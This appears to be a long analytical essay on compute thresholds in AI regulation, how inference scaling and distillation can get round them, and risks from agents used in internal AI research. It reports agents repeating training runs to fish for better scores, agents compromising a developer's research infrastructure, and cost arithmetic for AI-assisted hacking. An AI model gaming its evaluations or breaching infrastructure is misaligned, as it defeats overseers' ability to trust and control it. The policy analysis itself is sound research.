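| Rule | Threshold | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Running the finished model |
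|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Counts | Counts under the general wording | Counts | Does not count |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Counts | Counts | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not mentioned |

The US order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the first government rule to use such a threshold. It required companies to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. It also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

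New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

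Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as otherwise centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

Some proposals would ban training above a compute threshold. In 2025 the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, drafted a treaty that would do this. Governments would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24, or above 10^23 if the run further trains an existing model. The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of the compute at which California starts to require reports.

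### Modifying someone else's model

A separate question is whether a company that fine-tunes an open model must count the compute used to train the original, which may already exceed the threshold. If it must, a start-up could become a regulated frontier developer after a week of fine-tuning on a few chips.

California's definition of a frontier developer covers only those who have used, or intend to use, enough compute themselves to pass the threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of 10^26.

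All three rules assume that a small amount of extra training adds only a small amount of danger. That assumption is weak for fine-tuning that removes safety training, which can make a model more willing to help with an attack while using little compute.

### What the revenue test adds

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report and to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to the National Law Review. Developers with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from their internal use of models. The California State Assembly analysis of the bill defines catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

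The revenue test spares new companies the cost of the heavier duties. Revenue is also a very rough measure of how much a developer's models are run, because the leading developers earn most of their money by selling inference. But free and internal use bring in no revenue, and a well-funded laboratory with no products could train a very capable model and still face only the lighter duties.

The test also lags behind growth because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A developer that grew from $200 million in 2026 to $1 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. That is a long delay in an industry where leading companies have been growing about fivefold a year.

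### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The most important reason to use training compute as a threshold is that models trained with more compute are generally more capable. Researchers have found that a model's average error in predicting text, called its loss, falls smoothly as training compute, data and model size increase together. Practical abilities are less predictable. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Smaller versions could barely do arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests score answers. If the jumps are real, regulators have a good reason to look closely at any model trained with an unusually large amount of compute, before anyone knows what it can do.

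Compute is also easier to use as a threshold than most alternatives. A developer can estimate it before training starts, which is why California's definition also covers developers who intend to use that much compute. But a test of dangerous abilities needs a model that already exists. Developers can't easily avoid using compute, and they already record it for their own purposes.

Finally, large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold excludes universities and most small companies. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) of Epoch AI use a formula that shows how expensive:

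cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

If Nvidia's H800 chip, with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, does 15% to 35% of its rated arithmetic during pre-training and costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $120 million to $560 million, and 10^25 would cost a tenth as much. Many companies could therefore afford to cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but not California's of 10^26. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $141 million on all its research and development compute in a year, and less than a quarter of that went on the runs that produced its released models. It could perhaps have paid for one run of 10^25 FLOP but not for one of 10^26.

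Outsiders can use the same formula to check a count only roughly. Suppose an inspector knows that a developer used 100 million H800 hours. At 15% utilisation and 16-bit precision, that is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilisation and 8-bit precision, for which the chip's peak speed is 1.5 times as high, it is 1.9 × 10^26. The inspector would need the developer's records to tell whether the run exceeded California's threshold.

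### The experiments that don't count

Before a final training run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with each company's total spending on research and development compute.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
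| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending totals for the two Chinese companies come from their stock market listing documents. The percentages are less certain because Denain and Wu had to estimate the training compute of several models. One family of video models accounts for much of MiniMax's total, and leaving it out lowers the company's percentage to about 12%. Three companies are also a small sample. Anthropic has begun to publish data on how it allocates compute, as it explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and more such disclosures would help.

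These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. Suppose a final run takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP and 10% of the spending, and experiments use chips half as efficiently. The experiments then add about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the whole project uses roughly five times California's threshold even though the final run falls just below it.

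A law that counted experiments, though, could cover the company that discovered a method and exempt one that copied it, even if their models were equally capable. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns which ideas worked could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost. Counting only the compute that goes into the model treats the two companies alike, but regulators then learn nothing about a company's research until it starts a run large enough to count.

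### Criticisms and the filter reply

A fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer would need a sixteenth of the compute to reach the same capability after three years. The 10^26 threshold dates from the executive order of October 2023. By late 2026, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at that time by using about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold.

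The standard reply is that the best models will still be the ones trained with the most compute. On this view, a threshold would catch each dangerous ability when it first appears, and governments and companies would have time to prepare defences before smaller developers could reproduce it cheaply. This works only if someone adjusts the threshold as conditions change. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, but changing California's requires a new act of the legislature.

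Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. Ansari summarises four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using much more compute when the model runs. The first three involve some training, so a broad counting rule can include some of the compute they use. The fourth adds nothing to the compute counted under any of the laws, however much it improves the model's performance.

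*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned early on that the laws assumed bigger pre-training runs were the path to better models, just as companies were turning to other methods. Figures from OpenAI's models support this warning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss after pre-training but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on one index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A law that counted only pre-training compute would not have captured that difference, which is a good reason for the EU and California to count more than pre-training.

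Researchers who support thresholds mostly present them as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, with evaluations then used to determine whether a model is dangerous. Mistakes also do little harm when the duties are light. For example, a company that has to publish a report on a harmless model loses some staff time. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

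This reply works for harmless models above the threshold, but not for dangerous models below it, which nobody is required to examine. The threshold is useful as a filter only if few dangerous models fall below it, and that depends on how much compute the best models take.

### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan, 2026). Many took considerably less, and some of the models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier. The figure covers both pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by his colleague Sam McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

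The disclosure weakens the claim that a 10^26 threshold catches new abilities when they first appear, because it concerns models at the frontier, not cheap copies made a year later. SB 53 doesn't count a model below the threshold as a "frontier model", so it doesn't require a transparency report for such a model. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but the law wouldn't require a less careful company with equally efficient methods to do so.

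The law probably still applies to Anthropic, because a company that has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, thinks the largest Claude models may well have used more. He also argues that the threshold may keep some value. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as he supposes, and newer methods are about three times as efficient, an equally good model would still take about 10^26 FLOP, but another threefold improvement would bring it below the threshold.

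The disclosure is a bigger problem for treaties than for reporting laws, as backslashN points out, because treaties rely on monitoring the chip clusters that are large enough to train dangerous models. At 25% utilisation, about 52,000 H800 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A government that wanted to stop a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty, would have to find a cluster of about 520 chips.

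California could lower its threshold to 10^25 FLOP. The revenue test would limit the burden on smaller companies, which would face only the lighter duties, but the state would have to lower the number again as methods improved. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition. The law requires it to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A FLOP count is easy to apply before training and reasonably simple, but hard for outsiders to verify. For example, before Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, clearly above the current threshold. He now thinks that some of them were probably below it.

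## Whether more inference can replace training compute

A developer who keeps a model below a training-compute threshold can still get better results by letting it run longer on each task, and none of the laws count that compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined what this means for regulation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and revised the argument later that year in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He describes two ways past a threshold. A finished model can perform like one trained with much more compute if it uses extra inference on a user's task. A developer can also use extra inference during training to produce data for a stronger model to learn from.

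### A small model that runs for longer

The argument about finished models has four steps:

1. Laws use training compute as a threshold because it predicts how capable a model will be.
2. A finished model also does better on many tasks when it has more inference compute.
3. One kind of compute can replace the other. Ord estimates that ten times more inference on a task often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training.
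4. A model below the threshold can therefore match one above it, if someone pays to run it for long enough.

Ord turns the third step into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten:

effective OOMs = OOMs of pre-training + 0.7 × OOMs of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is at a tenth of the EU's threshold. Running it with 10,000 times the usual inference would improve its performance as much as increasing its training compute by 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, orders of magnitude. It would then perform almost like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is ten times California's threshold.

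Using 10,000 times the usual inference takes relatively little compute if it is done for only a few tasks. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, 2023) gives a rule that generating one token takes roughly the square root of the FLOP used to train the model. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that is 10^12 FLOP per token, or 10^15 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Multiplying by 10,000 gives 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the training compute. An attacker with one valuable target could easily pay for that. A provider answering a billion requests this way would need 10^28 FLOP.

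The third step is the weakest, because inference can't replace training compute indefinitely. Ord acknowledges that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more inference adds nothing. He is encouraged by OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini on one test. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison mixes the effects of inference and training. Ord is more cautious in his second paper, where he notes that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that thresholds may still be worth keeping because models with more training also benefit from extra inference.

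Because the largest models stay ahead, training-compute thresholds can still help a regulator find the most capable ones. That lead makes no difference if the aim is to catch every model that could help someone design a pathogen, since a smaller model below the threshold might be able to as well.

### Estimates from before reasoning models

Villalobos and Atkinson made their estimates before developers began training models to reason at length. They studied five techniques, including tree search in board games, asking a model to write out its reasoning, and repeated sampling, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the user keeps the best answer.

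| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that need reasoning in steps or split into easier parts | 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |

The last row depends on repeated sampling. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

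1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. This helps only if the successful attempt can be identified, for example by running an automatic test on a computer program. Villalobos and Atkinson suggest hacking as one of the few important tasks of this kind. They had low confidence in the last row because they had extended a curve over twice the range of its data, and because gains on an easier mathematics test leveled off.

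A model with no chance of solving the problem gains nothing from more attempts. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of later studies, similarly argues that small models need a useful success rate before extra inference can make up for their size. It also concludes that no fixed number converts between training compute and inference compute.

Companies with many users have a reason to do the opposite and use more training compute to reduce inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training compute cuts inference by nine-tenths, the company can get the same results with 10 units of each, a total of 20 instead of 101. This tends to push large providers towards the training compute thresholds. People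 with few but high-stakes tasks have the most to gain from using more inference to make up for less training.

### A test with public benchmark scores

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested both of Ord's routes in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He did the work during a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty relies on training thresholds. He combined scores and token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. His main analysis covers four tests: graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics, expert questions from many fields, and reasoning over long documents. For each test, he sorted the results into eight bands by number of output tokens and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

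Ruiloba Portilla found that scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off, for models from every half-year he examined. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million output tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

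The corrected figure of 1.2 slightly helps Ord's case, because his factor of 0.7 implies that replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7) orders of magnitude of inference. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla roughly agree on the rate but differ on how far it extends. Ord's example needs it to hold for three orders of magnitude of training compute, and the plateaus suggest that it stops holding sooner.

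The rate is uncertain. Each training band is half an order of magnitude wide, so models in the two bands could differ in training compute by anywhere from 3-fold to 30-fold. Most figures for closed models are estimates, and Kaplan's disclosure about Claude suggests that outsiders tend to guess too high. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute. Under the square-root rule, the smaller models would use about a third as many FLOP per token, so 14 times as many tokens would take about 4.5 times as much compute.

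For a cleaner comparison, Ruiloba Portilla looked at two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took about nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. Epoch AI estimates that both are below the EU's threshold. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one.

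Ruiloba Portilla concludes that larger models gain more from inference on harder tests. If so, inference is a poor replacement for training on the hardest tasks, but he also writes that it substitutes most effectively on those tasks. The evidence is weak either way, because each slope is based on only two points, the model's low and high reasoning settings.

He is also inconsistent on whether the returns to inference are improving. In his summary he reports no consistent trend in the gain per token, but in his conclusion he says that slopes are steepening on some tests. The results fit the summary better, because the slope for competition mathematics fell steadily and the others went up and down. The number of tokens at which scores peak did generally rise, except on the long-document test, so newer models can use more inference before their scores level off.

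The analysis leaves out repeated sampling, which Ruiloba Portilla lists as future work, and long agent sessions. Both uses of inference matter a lot for dangerous tasks. If the models answered each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions once, 1.6 million tokens is about 8,000 per question, while a coding agent can process millions on one task. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that gains levelled off across 19 open models, but it has the same gap because each model answered in a single pass.

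Some small models have done better than these averages suggest. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) report that the very small open model Qwen3-4B matched OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting by using a method that combines many attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The researchers expect such gains to hold only within limits, but worry that people who want to misuse AI could turn to open models, which are harder to safeguard.

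### What agents do with larger budgets

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that agents make the problem worse and identifies three gaps in current rules. The first is threshold decoupling, where a developer can reach frontier capability without the stricter duties by combining a training run below the threshold with heavy inference. The second is evaluation staleness, where safety tests at a fixed inference budget miss what the model can do with a larger one. The third is reasoning opacity, where auditors often can't see a model's reasoning, and what they do see may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

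DeepSeek-R1 is the main example of a strong model trained with less compute than regulatory thresholds specify. It matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, well below the EU's threshold. R1 is weaker evidence that inference replaced training, because o1 also reasons at length before answering, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach R1 to do so. Better training methods may explain much of the result.

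The paper also warns that agents' total inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train the model. That is true when summed over all of a model's users, but a single task is very unlikely to come close, since even 10 million newly generated tokens would use only 10^19 FLOP on the model in the earlier example.

The case for evaluation staleness is stronger, because researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have measured it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

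| Test | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
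| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Gains on TerminalBench were small, partly because the budget rose by only about a third. All six models were still improving at the limit.

On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points if they were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 if they were not. This matters for hacking because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked. On a set of 71 narrow hacking tasks, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when token budgets for attacks on simulated networks rose from 10 million to 100 million. The operator needed no special skill to get these gains.

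These gains require exponentially more tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 5 points, raising the rate from 20% to 60% takes eight doublings, or 256 times as many tokens.

Not all of these gains show inference replacing training. Large jobs need many tokens whoever does them, and Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute on a job of the same size. *Odysseys* (2026) shows that a tight step limit can make an agent look less able than it is. When the limit for Claude Opus 4.6 on long web-browsing tasks rose from 100 steps to 200, its rate of complete success rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. Many of the earlier failures were probably tasks that the agent could do but had too few steps to finish. Even if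 every run that reached the new limit had eventually succeeded, 14% of the tasks would still have failed for other reasons.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* allows a more direct comparison between a weaker and a stronger model. It measures hacking tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
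|---|---|---|
| A recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

With 20 times the budget, the weaker model outperforms the frontier model running on the small budget, as Ord's argument predicts, but it remains far behind the frontier model running on the large budget. An evaluator who tested both models at 2.5 million tokens would underestimate each by a factor of six or seven.

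Training also affects how much a model gains from inference. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder problems at large budgets, and the two oldest models levelled off earliest on FrontierMath. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents improving other models made about 90% of their gains on an easier mathematics test in the first half of their token budget. On harder tests, extra tokens helped them refine their plan but not find a better one.

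The best way to divide a budget also depends on the model. In *Infrathon* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up AI software, one long run beat several short runs with the same total chip time in 9 of 12 comparisons, and all three exceptions involved Claude.

These agent studies don't show how much inference is needed to replace a given amount of training compute, because most of the developers haven't disclosed their training compute. Together with the earlier estimates, they suggest that extra inference can replace one or perhaps two orders of magnitude of training compute on suitable tasks. With enough inference, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, could then match a model trained with nearly 10^26 FLOP and run normally on those tasks. The evidence for Ord's jump from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP is much weaker, and is limited to tasks where a model can make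 a huge number of attempts and check each one with little compute.

### Inference that trains the next model

In Ord's other route, a developer uses extra inference to improve a model's answers, which researchers call amplification. The developer then trains a new model on those answers to match their quality without the extra inference, which is called distillation. The developer can then amplify the new model and repeat the process.

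The best example is Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which began with an untrained network. The system played 25,000 games against itself, calling the network thousands of times to search through possible moves, and then trained the network to predict the results of the search. After 36 hours of repeating this cycle, it was better than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even without search, the final network played at a professional level, with a rating of 3,055.

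Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so every game gives reliable feedback. Programming and mathematics come close, because software can check many of the answers, but most other work does not. Ord writes that the process could also fail with language models because gains level off quickly, each round needs a larger model or takes too long, or the engineering takes years. In late 2025 he wrote that no AI company had been seen to use the method successfully on language models, which he took as a reason for doubt.

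Examples of a single round of the process are much easier to find. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models is similar, since the model learns from its own best attempts. Epoch AI assumes this training uses only 5% to 20% of a chip's rated speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training, because so much of the work is inference. The gains can be large, as the earlier comparison of o1 and o3 with GPT-4o showed. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1.

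However, using more compute for training after pre-training does not always help much. Ord estimates that xAI spent about 10^26 FLOP on this stage for Grok 4, and he saw no significant improvement from it. He later argued that matching the effect of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind this comparison are thin.

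Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that companies are preparing for the full loop, including changes in model size. In 2022, DeepMind researchers worked out how many weights give the best model for a given amount of training compute, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling laws. Ruiloba Portilla found that models are getting smaller relative to that size, by about half every 15 months, and that developers train them on more text to compensate. Smaller models produce reasoning data more cheaply, but they also serve customers more cheaply, so the trend would exist even if no company were trying to build such a loop.

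His other sign is the falling cost of inference. The cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's index fell by a median factor of 73 per year, but the estimate is unstable. A weighted average gives 32,000, and leaving out one score level that includes the very expensive o1 gives 27. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a factor of only 5 to 10 per year. A fall in price does not mean an equal fall in FLOP. A cheaper chip lowers the cost of producing synthetic data, but it does not reduce the number of operations a developer has to count toward a threshold.

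Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that his data can't show whether any company is running the loop. He considers this route the bigger challenge to thresholds, but the law can cover its compute more easily because the inference happens before the model is finished. The EU already counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, though California's definition doesn't mention it.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, and generating a token takes about 2 per weight. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. In each round of the loop, the model generates text and the developer trains it further on the best trillion tokens of that text.

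| Share of generated text worth keeping | Generating the text | Training on it | Total for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 |
| One-tenth | 2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^24 |

If the developer keeps only a tenth of the text, the total passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 in the second round. A narrow reading of California's definition would leave out the compute used to generate the text. The total would then be only 7.2 × 10^24 after two rounds, and it would take more than 150 rounds to reach California's threshold of 10^26.

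The calculation covers only a developer that generates its own data. Caparelli Piochi points out that a small model can also acquire a larger model's abilities by training on its outputs, without needing extra inference afterwards. Training the small model may take very little compute, even though training the larger one took a great deal.

Even where the compute counts, the law may apply too late. Ord notes that models above the EU threshold face oversight only once a company places them on the EU market. A company could therefore run several rounds of the loop and use the resulting model internally before regulators learned what it could do.

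## Risks that grow with how much a model is run

Extra inference can improve a single answer or produce more answers. The evidence that inference can replace training compute concerns better answers. When extra inference produces more answers, the quality of each stays the same, but more copies of a model can work, or the same copies can work for longer.

Running more copies of a model and using more inference per task both require the same chips. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each task takes 100 times the usual inference, those chips can do only 1% as many tasks. A model that is dangerous only with very heavy inference could therefore do far fewer tasks at first, but Li and Bye estimate that chips shipped through 2027 could run tens of millions of agents.

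Running more copies of a model increases some risks but hardly affects others. If one workable recipe for a pathogen is enough to cause a disaster, the danger depends on what the model can do in a single run. The harm from a fraud that takes a little money from each victim grows with the number of runs. With AI research, much depends on who runs the agents. A thousand agents could change how fast AI advances if a developer uses them to help build its next model, whereas using them to answer customers' questions is ordinary business.

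### Agents working on the next model

Developers use new models in their own research before outsiders can. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that reduced all ten of the measurable faults they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

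OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

METR, which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the effect on the overall pace of progress. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They found that Anthropic's scores on an index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively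 guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On those figures, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much weight to give it.

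A small trial gives a similar figure for one task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the trial compares two models, it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

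Agents do much worse when they have to run a whole project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 chip-hours to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this as being done "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it.

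In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggests that agents still do well on benchmarks because most benchmarks cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

Easy verification can't be the whole explanation, since Epoch AI's test also had a clear score. The standard of comparison matters too, because Epoch AI measured the agents against a successful published method, and most ideas that human researchers try never get that far. An agent could beat many researchers' proposals and still fall well short of that method.

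Together, the studies suggest that agents make human researchers faster but can't yet replace them. The speedup alone may matter, since the acceleration METR measured happened without full automation. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this kind of acceleration.

Doubling the number of agents would not necessarily double the pace of research. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that producing more code doesn't speed up research proportionally, though some of his colleagues disagree. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it ten times faster, the work as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding could only double the speed. Agents also use chips that could otherwise run the experiments they design. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI asked how much a million AI researchers, each better than the best human, would speed up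 progress, and concluded that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

Internal use is hard to govern because the developer decides how many agents to run, what they work on and who checks them, often before the public knows the model exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was about 1.7 with only released models and 1.9 with unreleased models added. METR (2026) therefore considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its release.

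METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

Restricting one model may do little to reduce a developer's total use of compute. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. In August it restricted its Astra model further because of possible hacking abilities. The chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell 59% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed chips went to other models, and the total fell by only about 2%.

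### More attempts for the same money

More inference helps an attacker in a simpler way, because

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

A hacking attempt that processes 50 million tokens costs about $40 at the average price per token in the 50-call session described earlier. If the attacker tries 1,000 targets and 1% of the attempts work, the ten break-ins cost $4,000 each. If prices fell 13-fold over the next year, the rate Roodman and Bye found, each break-in would cost about $300, even if the attacker's tools were no more capable.

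The calculation fails if the chance of success is close to zero. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, the attacker has to complete all of them in one attempt, and each step has the same independent chance of success.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 in 100 billion | 0.0035% |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 61% |
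| 90% | 12% | Practically certain |

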